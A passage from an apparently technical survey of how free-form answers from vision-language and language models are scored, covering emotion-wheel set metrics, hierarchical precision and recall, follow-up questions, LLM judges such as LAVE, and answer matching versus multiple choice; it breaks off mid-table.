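The usual method groups similar words and then compares the groups in the model's answer with those in the reference. Precision is the share of the model's groups that are also in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference groups that appear in the model's answer. F combines the two as it does for word overlap. Several words from one group count only once, so a model can't raise its precision by listing synonyms.

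The result depends heavily on how broad the groups are. Suppose the reference is "annoyed, anxious" and the model answers "irritated, worried, furious".

| Grouping | Reference groups | Model's groups | Precision | Recall | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | annoyed, anxious | irritated, worried, furious | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Synonyms | annoyance, anxiety | annoyance, anxiety, fury | 2/3 | 1 | 0.8 |
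| Core emotions | anger, fear | anger, fear | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Early versions used a language model to group all the labels before scoring. *Explainable Multimodal Emotion Recognition* (2023) used GPT-3.5, as did *MER 2024* (2024), a research competition that ranked entries by the plain average of precision and recall. That average favors long lists of labels. A model with a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 1 would get 0.6, while its F is 0.33. Lian and colleagues rank models by F instead.

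They also offer a replacement for GPT-3.5, because it costs money and the scores may become impossible to reproduce when OpenAI withdraws a version. The replacement uses emotion wheels, diagrams with a few core emotions at the centre and more specific ones further out. The scorer reduces each word to a base form, replaces synonyms with a word on the wheel, and then maps that word to the corresponding emotion at a chosen level. There is no agreed wheel, so the researchers use five. GPT-3.5 supplied the lists of synonyms and word forms, so the metric still depends on its judgments, but these no longer change between runs.

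The same answers from the audio model Qwen-Audio scored 20.5% when the scorer merged only word forms, 23.4% when it also merged synonyms, 38.1% with GPT-3.5's groups and 43.9% with the core emotions of the first wheel. The choice of grouping also changed rankings. SECap beat SALMONN, another audio model, by 32.9% to 28.8% with synonyms merged, but lost by 45.7% to 48.0% with GPT-3.5's groups.

Lian and colleagues conclude that wheels can replace GPT-3.5 because the two methods gave similar results across 12 models. For the first two wheels, the correlation was 0.94 at the middle level and 0.91 at the core level. This is good evidence that the cheaper method reproduces the older one's results, but it doesn't show that either method groups emotions as people would. Testing that would require human judgments of the groups or the scores.

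Wheel-based set scores are now in regular use, including in *AffectGPT-R1* (2025), *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) and *Follow the Clues, Frame the Truth* (2026). *AffectGPT-R1* averages precision and recall over all clips, computes F for each wheel, and then averages over the wheels. Computing F for each clip and then averaging can give a different score. For example, if one clip has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, and another has the reverse, F is 0.75 with the first method and 0.67 with the second.

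*AffectGPT-RL* maps every outer (detailed) label to the corresponding inner (core) one, which works against the purpose of free emotion labels. Lian and colleagues describe a clip that an older dataset labels "happy" and theirs labels "humor, mockery, irony". They showed four people both kinds of label for 20 clips, and 97.5% of the judgments rated the detailed labels more informative. A scorer that merges detailed labels into core emotions can't give a model credit for the extra information.

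## Credit for answers that are correct but too general

A model that answers "I see a conifer" when shown a photograph of a Norway spruce is correct, but less specific than the question asked for. Exact match and containment give that answer zero, the same score as "a rose". Snæbjarnarson, Du and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Taxonomy-Aware Evaluation of Vision-Language Models* to argue for partial credit, with "conifer" scoring above "rose" and below "Norway spruce". *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (2026) proposes the same order for open questions in general, with complete answers above incomplete ones, and incomplete ones usually above answers that add something false.

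Researchers have tried three ways to give credit for answers that are correct but too general. They measure how far down a tree of categories the answer reaches, ask the model a second question, or compute several scores and read them together.

### The shared path in a category tree

A category tree starts from a single root, such as "thing", and divides it into narrower categories until it reaches the leaves, such as "Norway spruce". The path of a category is the list of categories from the root down to it, counting both ends. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues place the model's answer on the tree and compare its path with that of the reference:

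hierarchical precision = categories on both paths / categories on the answer's path

hierarchical recall = categories on both paths / categories on the reference's path

Wrong information in the answer lowers precision, and missing information lowers recall. The evaluator averages precision and recall separately over all pictures, then combines the two averages into F with the same formula as for word overlap.

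Snæbjarnarson and colleagues illustrate the measures with pairs of labels. The path lengths below are the smallest that fit their published scores, and the last column gives the result of the F formula for each pair.

| Picture | Answer | True? | Shared, answer's and reference's categories | Precision | Recall | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train | a mode of transport | yes | 3, 3, 4 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
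| Stirling Castle | Château de Ranrouët | no | 5, 6, 6 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Telephoto lens | a lens cover | no | 4, 5, 6 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Pool (the game) | high jump | no | 2, 3, 3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Pith helmet | neckwear | no | 3, 4, 6 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

"A mode of transport" contains nothing false, so its precision is 3/3. It stops one step short of "train", so its recall is 3/4.

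An answer that names the wrong castle scores almost as well, because the two castles share every category except the last. On recall alone, it scores higher than the true answer about the train. That might be reasonable if the aim is to test whether the model recognised a castle, but it would mislead a tourist, because the two castles are in different countries.

A model that always answered with the root would have perfect precision, since the root lies on every path. Its recall would be 1 divided by the length of the reference's path. For the train, that gives a recall of 0.25 and an F of 0.40. Precision should therefore always be reported with recall. Counting the root also means that no answer can score zero.

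For the bird pictures, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues note that always answering "bird" gives a recall of 0.5. This fits a path of eight categories that starts at the root, reaches birds at the fourth level (class), and continues through order, family, genus and species. On such a path, "bird" has an F of 0.67, while a wrong species from the right genus scores 7/8 on both precision and recall, giving an F of 0.88. F therefore ranks a false answer above a true but general one, contrary to the order that *How Correct Is Your Answer?* recommends.

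Suppose a model is sure of the genus but not of the species. If it always stops at the genus, its precision is 1, its recall is 7/8 and its F is 0.93. If it always guesses the species and is right with probability p, its precision and recall both average 7/8 + p/8. Guessing gives the higher F when p is above about 47%. This is an improvement on exact match, which gives a model no reason to stop at the genus, but a user who would be harmed by a wrong species might want a much higher threshold than 47%.

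Developers can prioritize precision over recall. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues tried this on Llama 3.2 Vision in what they call a toy example. They had ChatGPT rewrite the prompt over 30 rounds, using the scores on 20 bird pictures as feedback. ChatGPT was instructed to keep precision near 1 and then raise recall.

The scores also depend on who drew the tree. If someone inserted "rail vehicle" between "mode of transport" and "train", the recall of the same answer would drop from 3/4 to 3/5. For everyday objects, the researchers built their tree from Wikidata, a public database in which a category can have several parents. They kept the longest path to each category and broke ties at random. They acknowledge that even trees made by experts are more detailed in some branches than others, so an average over many kinds of object combines scores on different scales.

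### Placing free text on the tree

Nobody would need a tree if ordinary text similarity already ordered answers in the same way. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues tested this on 100,000 pairs of category names. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two measures put all pairs in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. For recall, they used only answers that were true but too general. These are some of the results for a tree of 10,000 species:

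| Text measure | Agreement with precision | Agreement with recall |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Containment | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| ROUGE (word overlap) | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Sentence-BERT embeddings | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| CLIP, answer against label | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| CLIP, answer against picture | 0.35 | 0.49 |

Exact match does poorly because it gives nearly every pair a zero. ROUGE does as well as it does because some names share words, as in "gray seal" and "seal", but "conifer" and "Norway spruce" have no word in common. The embeddings track recall to some extent and precision hardly at all, so they give some idea of how vague a correct answer is but little idea of how wrong an incorrect one is.

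A tree brings its own difficulty, because a program has to decide which category "pines in the snow" belongs to. The one that Snæbjarnarson and colleagues wrote works as follows:

1. It uses CLIP to compute the similarity between the answer and every category name.
2. It looks for names that appear word for word in the answer, first among the ten most similar and then among the rest. If it finds several, it takes the one deepest in the tree.
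3. If it finds none, it looks for names that share a phrase of four, three or two words with the answer.
4. If that fails too and the best candidates are almost tied, it takes a broader category that at least four of them have in common.
5. Otherwise it takes the most similar name.

The researchers tested the program by assigning 416 model answers to categories by hand. The program chose the same category as they did for 47.1% of the answers, compared with 30.3% when using only the most similar name and 17.5% when using exact match. Many of its mistakes were small, since F between its placements and the human ones was 0.80.

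Other mistakes turned correct answers into wrong ones. One model answered "Dragonfly" for a gray petaltail, which is a dragonfly, but the program filed the answer under skimmers, a different family. GPT-4 answered "Crane" for a blue crane, and the program put it with the pelicans and herons. Errors can also favor the model. The program changed "Bird", the answer for a Hutton's vireo, to "perching birds", which is correct but more specific than the model's answer.

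Snæbjarnarson and colleagues report that hierarchical measures change the ranking of eight models considerably. The numbers behind that ranking are inconsistent, at least for everyday objects. GPT-4V gave the exact name for 78.9% of the pictures. Each of those answers should have a precision of 1, so the model's average precision should be at least 0.789, but the paper's supplement gives 0.168. Either the program misplaced most of the exactly matching names or the calculation contains a mistake. Either way, the rankings by precision and F are unreliable, and the definitions of the measures are the more useful part of the work.

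*Taxonomy-Aware Representation Alignment for Hierarchical Visual Recognition with Large Multimodal Models* (2026) avoids having to place answers in the tree by asking a four-option question at each level. The three wrong options are the labels from the same level that SigLIP, a CLIP-style model, rates as most similar to the picture. This tests how far down the tree a model can answer correctly, but it doesn't score free-form answers, and a random guess is right a quarter of the time at each level.

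### Levels of detail without a tree

A judge can sort answers by how specific they are without any tree. Angheben and colleagues gave Llama 3 72B the reference and the answer, but not the picture, and had it choose one of six categories:

| Category | Example (reference) | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | "cat" (dog) | left out |
| Abstention | "I don't know" | 1/4 |
| Generic | "dog" (samoyed) | 2/4 |
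| Less specific | "warbler" (golden-winged warbler) | 3/4 |
| Specific | "Panthera leo" (lion) | 4/4 |
| More specific | "samoyed" (dog) | 4/4 |

Correctness is the share of answers that are not wrong. Specificity is the average of the last column over those answers. The overall score is their harmonic mean, which has the same form as F. The judge has to mark an answer that names several options as wrong, so a model gains nothing by answering "robin or cardinal".

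A model that always replied "I don't know" would have a correctness of 1, a specificity of 0.25 and an overall score of 0.40, the same as the root answer for the train. A more worrying case is a program that ignores the picture and answers "car" throughout a car dataset and "aircraft" throughout an aircraft dataset. If the judge followed its instructions, it would label every answer generic, and the program would score 0.67. On the two datasets of this kind that Angheben and colleagues used, Qwen2.5VL-7B averaged 0.69, Qwen2.5VL-3B 0.63 and InternVL2.5-8B 0.59, so two of the three models scored below what this program would get. Anyone who publishes such a score should also report this baseline.

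The scores are low because the judge classed 74.5% of Qwen2.5VL-7B's answers about cars and aircraft as generic, and the model also made mistakes that a fixed answer avoids.

The top category has a different flaw, in that it can include wrong answers. If the reference is "dog", the picture shows a poodle and the model says "samoyed", a judge that can't see the picture will accept the answer as more specific. This rarely matters when references are detailed. Only 1.4% of Qwen2.5VL-7B's answers about flowers, food and pets were in this category. But after Angheben and colleagues trained the model to be specific, the share reached 13.6% on flowers.

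A single overall score can also hide a difference in error rates that users care about. Qwen2.5VL-7B scored 0.822 on flowers, food and pets when told to "Be specific", and 0.819 when told always to give the most detailed label and never to abstain. But 16.8% of its answers were wrong with the first prompt, compared with 23.6% with the second.

### Asking a follow-up question

When a model earns partial credit for answering "conifer" to a picture of a spruce, it may have been unable to identify the spruce, or it may have treated the general term as sufficient. To investigate this, Angheben and colleagues ran Qwen2.5VL-7B 64 times on each picture and kept the best answer. On cars and aircraft, the share of generic answers fell from 74.5% to 24.6%. They conclude that the model has more specific knowledge than its answers usually show. That is probably true, but 64 attempts also give it many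 chances to guess correctly by luck.

Ging and colleagues ask the model once more. Their procedure for ImageNet has four steps:

1. They crop the picture to the main object and ask a general question such as "What's this?"
2. They check the answer with ClipMatch, their version of nearest-label matching, which accepts it if the correct label has the most similar embedding of all 1,000.
3. If the answer fails, they compare it with every broader category above the correct label and pick the most similar one.
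4. If that similarity is at least 0.37, they use the category in a second question. After "A black dog standing in the water", they ask "What type of dog is this?" If the similarity is lower, they ask "What type of object is this?"

ClipMatch then scores the second answer. The cropping addresses a separate ambiguity about which object the question means. A model shown a whole picture from the category "porcupine" might describe "a tree with no leaves". Cropping alone raised the first-answer score of one version of BLIP-2 from 49.0% to 57.1%.

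| Model | First answer | After the follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 (OPT) | 57.1% | 67.2% |
| LLaVA | 45.1% | 57.1% |
| InstructBLIP (Vicuna) | 39.7% | 55.1% |
| BLIP | 24.5% | 34.7% |

The average score across all eight models tested rose by about 11 percentage points, from 38.4% to 49.6%. Ging and colleagues report a 32% improvement, which is the average relative gain. For activities in video frames, the gains were 5 to 10 points. The follow-up also made scores depend less on the wording of the first question. Across three wordings, the standard deviation of InstructBLIP's score fell from 3.3 points to 1.3.

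Some of the gain must come from models that knew the answer but had not given it, which the procedure is meant to credit. But only failed answers get a second attempt, so the score can't go down, and a model could also gain by guessing differently the second time.

The follow-up can also give away part of the answer, because its category comes from the correct label. If a model answers "a small wiry dog" and the most similar broader category is "terrier", the question "What type of terrier is this?" narrows ImageNet's 1,000 categories to 23. The threshold is meant to prevent this by allowing only categories that the model has in effect already named. But Ging and colleagues chose 0.37 by looking at examples, and two phrases can have similar embeddings without one implying the other.

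A hint reveals less about the correct answer when it is the same for every picture. Conti, Mancini and colleagues (2025), in *On Large Multimodal Models as Open-World Image Classifiers*, replaced "What type of object is in this image?" with "What type of flower is in this image?" for a flower dataset, and did the same for food, pets, cars, aircraft and textures. On average, this turned 12.5% of the generic answers into specific ones. This seems the better method when all the pictures belong to one domain, because it doesn't need a tree, a threshold or the correct label, but it can't work for a mixed collection like ImageNet.

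### The human study behind the choice of metric

The size of the gain depends on the metric. On ImageNet, the follow-up added an average of about 5 points under containment, compared with 11 under ClipMatch, and BLIP-2 finished at 40.3% rather than 67.2%. Containment misses synonyms, while ClipMatch can match an answer to the right label by luck, so the true figures are probably between the two.

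Ging and colleagues compared 15 metrics with human judgments, but on ordinary questions from VQA v2. They used short answers from BLIP-2 and long ones from LLaVA, and computed the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when plotting a metric's scores against people's gives a rising straight line.

| Metric | Both models | BLIP-2 | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 as judge, with ten examples | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
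| Containment | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| METEOR | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Exact match | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.00 |
| BERTScore | 0.22 | 0.36 | −0.08 |

METEOR does quite well on each model separately but much worse on the two together, probably because it gives long answers lower scores than short ones of the same quality. This is a serious fault in a metric for comparing models. Ging and colleagues recommend GPT-4 where the budget allows and containment for large comparisons. They warn that containment may agree less well with people once developers start tuning their models to it, which is plausible because containment doesn't penalize extra words.

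The study didn't include ClipMatch, which needs a fixed list of labels that VQA v2 doesn't have. It also provides little evidence about overly general answers, since most VQA v2 references are everyday words and few answers are correct but too broad. Its results support using containment for ordinary questions, but they aren't evidence for the 11-point gain from follow-ups.

### Several metrics read together

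Conti and colleagues keep the first answer and score it in four ways:

- **Text inclusion** is containment.
- **Llama inclusion** is the verdict of Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model that reads the question, the answer and the label and returns 1 or 0.
- **Semantic similarity** is the cosine between the Sentence-BERT embeddings of the whole answer and the label.
- **Concept similarity** splits the answer into parts and takes the highest cosine between any part and the label.

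Semantic similarity and concept similarity differ mainly in how they treat long answers. In "a photo of an elephant in the room", the extra words pull the sentence's embedding away from "elephant", which lowers semantic similarity. Concept similarity can pick out "elephant", but it has the same weakness as containment, because additional guesses can raise the score and never lower it.

Llama inclusion and concept similarity together divide the answers into four groups. An answer counts as correct if it passes Llama inclusion and as specific if its concept similarity is at least 0.6, a threshold the researchers call arbitrary.

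| | Concept similarity high | Concept similarity low |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama accepts** | Correct and specific: "mobile phone" for a cellphone | Correct but generic: "food" for a Caesar salad |
| **Llama rejects** | Wrong but specific: "pasta salad" for a Caesar salad | Wrong and generic: "sofa" for a dalmatian |

The division is useful because "food" and "pasta salad" are different kinds of failure and need different remedies. The name of the last group is misleading, since "sofa" isn't generic, only unrelated to the label. Some answers in the group aren't wrong, such as "handheld device" for a cellphone, which Llama rejected. Conti and colleagues also ran an image-tagging model on the pictures, and in 30–60% of the supposedly wrong cases it listed the object named in the answer, so the model being scored had often described a different object in the same picture.

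The metrics contradict each other on the two datasets with the most specific categories, car and aircraft models. The table gives scores out of 100 and ranks among the 13 language models.

| Model | Text inclusion | Llama inclusion | Concept similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 0.0 (joint last) | 76.7 (1st) | 32.4 (13th) |
| Idefics2 8B | 0.0 (joint last) | 67.0 (2nd) | 33.6 (12th) |
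| Qwen2-VL 2B | 12.9 (1st) | 60.7 (6th) | 62.3 (1st) |
| InternVL2 8B | 2.3 (2nd) | 32.5 (13th) | 49.4 (2nd) |

LLaVA-OneVision never produced a full label, yet Llama accepted three quarters of its answers. That is more than the 69.2% that SigLIP scored when it could choose from the list of correct names. On aircraft alone, Llama accepted 68.9% of LLaVA-OneVision's answers, though none gave the full name, while SigLIP chose the right name 46.0% of the time. Llama inclusion is therefore a poor measure of how well a model identifies aircraft.

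The judge's prompt explains most of this. It allows a positive reply if the answer describes the target, if the answer includes the target or a synonym, or if the target is "generic but it is related to the answer". "Car" does describe an Audi, so it meets the first condition. The third condition, read literally, covers the opposite case, in which the label is broad and the answer narrow. But "related" is a loose word, and a small model may well apply it to any two things of the same kind. Generic answers therefore pass mostly because the prompt has no instruction to reject them, and adding one might have changed the ranking.

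The 76.7 is best read as the share of answers that were roughly true, whether or not they were detailed. The 0.0 isn't a fair measure either, because one of the two datasets is Stanford Cars, whose labels include the year.

The choice of metric matters more when the categories are finer. For common objects and places, Llama inclusion and concept similarity rank the 13 models almost identically, with a Spearman correlation of 0.98 calculated from the published scores. For cars and aircraft, the same calculation gives −0.63, so models that do well on one metric tend to do badly on the other. Any reasonable metric will rank the better model higher if most answers have about the right level of detail, but if most are too general, whether a cautious or a specific model ranks first depends on the metric.

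The choice also affects advice about prompts. Conti and colleagues found that adding "Be specific" made every model worse, with more wrong answers of both kinds. Angheben and colleagues found that a similar instruction raised Qwen2.5VL-7B's overall score on cars and aircraft from 0.69 to 0.75, although wrong answers also rose from 8.1% to 11.0%. The two results don't strictly conflict, because the models and prompts differ. But the second score gives explicit credit for each step towards the full name, and that credit can outweigh a few more mistakes.

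Angheben and colleagues also ran Conti and colleagues' metrics on Qwen2.5VL-7B before and after training it to be specific. On cars and aircraft, text inclusion rose from 16.4 to 24.9 and concept similarity from 68.4 to 75.4, while Llama inclusion fell from 70.4 to 63.8. That fall seems to reflect extra mistakes rather than a bias toward vague answers, because the share of wrong answers, as measured by Angheben and colleagues' own six-way judge, rose by almost the same amount, from 8.1% to 14.5%. The extra detail does not seem to have earned any credit in Llama inclusion, even though the share of generic answers dropped from 74.5% to 5.1%.

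## Language models that compare an answer with a reference

Word overlap and embeddings compare an answer with a reference without considering the question. A language model acting as a judge can read the question as well. Suppose the question is "What country's flag is shown?", the references are "usa" and "united states of america", and the model answers "american". VQA accuracy gives this answer 0, but a judge can recognise that it refers to the right country. This example comes from Mañas and colleagues' tests of LAVE (LLM-Assisted VQA Evaluation), an early judge of this kind that they described in 2023.

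### How LAVE rates an answer

LAVE's prompt contains a description of the task, eight worked examples, and the new question with its references and the model's answer. It doesn't include the image. Each worked example ends with a one-sentence explanation and a rating from 1 (wrong) to 3 (correct), with 2 for ambiguous or incomplete answers. A short program reads the rating r from the last character of the judge's output and converts it to a score:

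score = (r − 1)/2

The possible scores are therefore 0, 0.5 and 1. These are some of the worked examples:

| Question | References | Answer | Rating | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What type of fruit is in the picture? | apple | fruit | 1 | 0 |
| How many people are in the picture? | four (once), three (three times), two (twice) | a few | 2 | 0.5 |
| What are the people in the picture doing? | sitting | they are resting | 2 | 0.5 |
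| What type of sculpture is this? | horse statue | horse | 3 | 1 |

The examples show the judge how to score vague answers. "Fruit" gets no credit because the question asks for the type, while "a few" gets half credit. An evaluator who wants a different policy can replace the examples.

Yes/no questions have their own set of eight examples, which are stricter than VQA accuracy when annotators disagree. An answer that seven of ten annotators gave gets a 3 and one that five or six gave gets a 2, whereas VQA accuracy would give all of these answers full marks.

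The prompt requires the judge to give its rationale before the rating. A language model writes one token at a time, so this order lets the rationale influence the rating instead of only justifying a rating already given.

LAVE also drops any reference that occurs less than 25% as often as the most common one, because rare references may be annotators' mistakes. If seven people typed "red", two "scarlet" and one "pink", the cut-off is 1.75, so LAVE drops only "pink". With ten annotators, the filter removes nothing unless at least five of them agree. It can also discard useful detail, such as the breed when eight people typed "dog" and one typed "Newfoundland".

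### Agreement with people in 2023

Mañas and colleagues tested LAVE on the same 22,000 or so human-rated answers that they used for the older metrics. They ran it with GPT-3.5 and two open models, Flan-T5 and Vicuna. The table gives Spearman correlations with human judgments, multiplied by 100.

| Metric | All questions | Yes/no | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAVE with GPT-3.5 | 68.9 | 88.4 | 65.7 |
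| LAVE with Flan-T5 | 65.0 | 78.3 | 63.2 |
| LAVE with Vicuna | 64.1 | 78.2 | 61.8 |
| VQA accuracy with edit distance | 63.9 | 89.6 | 59.3 |
| CIDEr | 63.9 | 89.1 | 60.6 |
| VQA accuracy | 60.1 | 91.4 | 56.6 |
| S-BERTScore | 56.6 | 83.6 | 52.5 |
| BERTScore | 31.5 | 75.8 | 28.9 |

GPT-3.5 gave a clear improvement, but the two open models barely beat a string rule that needs almost no compute. On yes/no questions, which made up about an eighth of the set, ordinary VQA accuracy did best. Over 38% of these questions had both "yes" and "no" among their references, which made the judges' ratings less reliable. The judges could also accept "tile" as an answer to "Is the floor made of wood?", although people wanted a yes or a no. The results support using a string rule for yes/no questions and a judge for the rest.

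The benefit also depended on the number of references. For BLIP-2's answers to VG-QA, which has one reference per question, replacing VQA accuracy with GPT-3.5 raised the correlation from 41.2 to 60.2. For its answers to VQA v2, which has ten, the correlation rose only from 71.5 to 74.3. For one version of the older model BLIP on VQA v2, it fell slightly, from 84.9 to 83.6. BLIP gave more wrong answers, and GPT-3.5 accepted some of them, such as "sink" for "What is this kind of sink called?"

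No metric could have come close to 100 on this test, because the human annotators disagreed with each other. Their agreement was 0.62 by Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that allows for more than two raters. Some questions have no clear answer, and annotators disagreed about whether "kitten" answers a question about a cat's breed.

To find out which parts of the prompt mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time, using Flan-T5 and a separate set of 4,000 answers. The average correlation was 66.7 with the full prompt, 59.1 with one worked example instead of eight, 64.9 without the filter, and 65.6 without the rationale. The effect of the rationale differed between datasets. For BLIP-2's answers, asking for one raised the correlation from 58.7 to 67.5 on VQA v2 but lowered it from 63.9 to 61.6 on VG-QA. Mañas and colleagues suggest that this is because a judge has more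 to reason about when ten references conflict than when there is only one.

Evaluators have since replaced LAVE's models with much stronger ones, such as Qwen2.5-14B in *VISTAQA* and DeepSeek-Chat in Ye and colleagues' audit of rejected answers. The correlations above reflect what judges could do in 2023 and are weak evidence about current ones. The basic design has changed less, although many newer judges return only "correct" or "incorrect" and need no worked examples.

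### Testing scorers on reworded answers

A single correlation can't show whether a scorer treats "elephants" and "These are elephants" alike. Ji and colleagues built a dataset to test this in 2024. They collected answers from five multimodal models to questions from four datasets, and left out every answer that was identical to its reference. Three people rated how similar each remaining answer was to the reference, on a scale from 0 to 10. The researchers then made reworded versions of each of the 3,592 items, which gave the test three parts:

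1. The original answer and the original reference.
2. The answer rewritten as a sentence, and the original reference.
3. The original answer, and a reference replaced by a synonym or a different word form.

Since the rewording is meant to preserve the meaning, a good scorer should give an item about the same score in all three parts. Ji and colleagues define three measures:

alignment = average over the three parts of the Spearman correlation with people's ratings

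consistency = log(1 / average variance of an item's three scores)

generalisation = log(1 / variance of alignment across the four source datasets)

If a scorer gives an item scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, their variance is about 0.0067. An average variance of that size would give a consistency of about 5.0, using natural logarithms.

| Scorer | Alignment (× 100) | Consistency | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
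| BLEU-4 (word overlap) | −1.5 | 4.23 | 11.25 |
| METEOR | 10.7 | 7.25 | 9.34 |
| ChatGPT | 20.3 | 5.21 | 8.35 |
| Voyage-lite-02 (embeddings) | 29.1 | 11.81 | 6.78 |
| Sentence-BERT | 44.2 | 8.79 | 8.55 |
| Ji and colleagues' scorer, based on RoBERTa-large | 57.2 | 9.53 | 8.67 |
| Ji and colleagues' scorer, based on Llama 2 7B | 58.1 | 9.46 | 8.87 |

Consistency and generalisation mean little without alignment. A scorer that gave every answer 0.5 would have zero variance and therefore infinite consistency. Halving a scorer's scores would raise its consistency by about 1.4 without changing how it ranks answers. BLEU-4 has nearly the highest generalisation among the scorers tested because it performs about equally badly on all four datasets, as Ji and colleagues point out.

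Their own scorer computes embeddings, but they trained it to detect the differences that matter in short answers. The training moves the embeddings of synonyms closer together, along with those of a short answer and a sentence containing it. It moves apart the embeddings of opposites, and of sentences in which another answer has replaced the right one. Without the training on synonyms and opposites, the alignment of a smaller version fell from 56.4 to 40.4.

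The comparison favours this scorer over the general-purpose models, which had no special preparation for the test. Some of the scorer's training questions came from the same four datasets as the test questions, although from different portions, and ChatGPT and a dictionary of synonyms supplied rewordings for both training and testing.

The low result for ChatGPT seems to conflict with LAVE's, where GPT-3.5 beat every embedding method, but differences between the two tests could explain this. Mañas and colleagues asked people whether an answer was correct, while Ji and colleagues asked how similar it was to the reference. Ji and colleagues also removed answers that equalled the reference, which are the easiest to score. Their result is good evidence that a general model with a simple prompt could be a poor judge of similarity in 2024, but it doesn't show that such a model was worse at recognising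 correct answers.

In a trial on A-OKVQA, a dataset of questions that need outside knowledge, mPLUG-Owl answered only in sentences and scored 0.0 on VQA accuracy. LXMERT, an older model that gives short answers, scored 37.3. Sentence-BERT also put LXMERT ahead, by 83.6 to 82.7, but Ji and colleagues' scorer put mPLUG-Owl ahead, by 69.1 to 67.9. Ji and colleagues support their scorer's ranking with individual examples in which LXMERT's short answers were wrong but scored well. Settling a difference this small would require human ratings of all the answers.

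### Judging with and without a reference

All the scorers above use a reference. A judge can also decide whether an answer is right from the question and the answer alone. Both methods are called "LLM-as-a-judge", but the tasks are very different.

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) compare multiple choice with answer matching, their name for judging with a reference, on text-only questions. They propose answer matching as a replacement for multiple-choice tests, whose options can give away the answer. They trained a small language model to pick the right option without seeing the question or its images, and it reached 51% on MMMU-Pro, which has ten options per question.

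Their first test used difficult competition problems from the MATH dataset. A rule-based program can check these answers reliably, so the researchers treated its results as correct. They measured agreement with Scott's pi, which has the same formula as kappa but computes chance agreement from the average of the two raters' acceptance rates. If 80% of answers are correct and a scorer accepts everything, the average rate is 0.9 and chance agreement is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Pi is then (0.80 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about −0.11, while kappa is 0.

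| Method | Scott's pi |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 with the reference | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-1.7B with the reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 without the reference | 0.72 |
| Model being tested marks each option true or false | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |

A 1.7-billion-parameter model with a reference answer graded far better than a 671-billion-parameter model without one. In the fourth row, marking each option true or false put the tested model's accuracy at about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but the two methods often credited the model on different questions. A plausible average therefore doesn't show that a method grades individual answers correctly.

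The researchers needed people to grade answers in ordinary language. They took 800 responses to MMLU-Pro and 792 to GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from four language models. Two of the researchers graded each set by comparing the responses with the references, using web searches and calculators. They kept only questions that both considered specific enough to answer without options and that had a single right answer. This left 493 questions from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond. Recent judge models with a reference agreed with a person on these questions about as well as the two people agreed with each other, and even Qwen3-4B came close. Judges without a reference did clearly worse, and more than 80% of the errors by the strongest of them, DeepSeek-V3 and o4-mini, were wrong answers accepted as correct.

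One of the questions shows why the reference helps so much. The task is to find the total change in entropy when nitrogen gas doubles its volume in a reversible expansion at constant temperature. A model answered 2.89 J/K, which is the change for the gas alone. The surroundings lose the same amount, so the total is 0. A judge with the reference only has to compare 2.89 with 0, while a judge without it has to notice the word "total" and know the physics, and may well repeat the model's mistake.

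When a question has one right answer, checking an answer without a reference can be nearly as hard as answering the question. Chandak and colleagues found that models' accuracy at checking options one by one was close to their accuracy at producing answers. Recognising that an answer and a reference mean the same thing requires much less knowledge, and current models are good at it.

The advantage of having a reference can disappear when a question has many correct answers. If the task is to draw any network that contains a loop, a judge can easily check for a loop, but comparing the drawing with one stored example would reject almost every correct answer. Similarly, if the task is "Name something red in this picture", the reference is "the bus" and the answer is "the traffic light", the judge needs to see the picture or have a complete list of the red things in it.

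The study's agreement figures are for questions that suit the method. An automatic filter removed more than half of MMLU-Pro before the grading began, and the remaining questions were more often numerical. The human graders also treated the references as correct, so their grades can't be used to find wrong references. The comparison between judges is still fair, because all of them graded answers to the same questions.

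The judge's prompt also has weaknesses. It requires an answer to contain at least as much information as the reference, so "dog" fails when the reference is "Labrador", but "Labrador" passes when the reference is "dog". It also allows "additional possible correct answers", so a model might pass by listing several guesses. Chandak and colleagues didn't test whether models could exploit this. For numbers, the prompt requires an error below 1%, calculated as the difference divided by the mean of the two values. Unlike ChartQA's formula, this one works when the reference is 0, but it still accepts 1990 when the correct year is 2006, unless the judge ignores the instruction.

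### Agreement in recent image benchmarks

*VISTAQA* contains 1,157 questions about photographs, diagrams and other images, which models must answer in their own words. Its judge receives the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, but not the image. The researchers compared two judges and exact match with human verdicts on 250 responses, chosen so that about half were correct.

| Scorer | Cohen's kappa |
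|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.864 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.840 |
| Exact match | 0.000 |

Exact match rejected every response, including the roughly 120 correct ones, so its F1 for finding correct answers was 0. It still agreed with people on 52% of the responses because about half were incorrect. The gap between the two judges amounts to about three verdicts, so *VISTAQA* reasonably uses the smaller one.

In *KMMMU*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2026) tested a judge on harder material. The benchmark has 3,466 illustrated questions from Korean examinations, some multiple-choice and some open. The scoring procedure first extracts the final answer, and Gemini 2.5 Flash then decides whether it matches the reference. Three people checked 600 responses, 100 from each of six models, and could see both the image and the reference. The table gives plain percentages of agreement.

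| Model that answered | Person with person | Judge with people, extracted answer | Judge with people, whole response |
|---|---|---|---|
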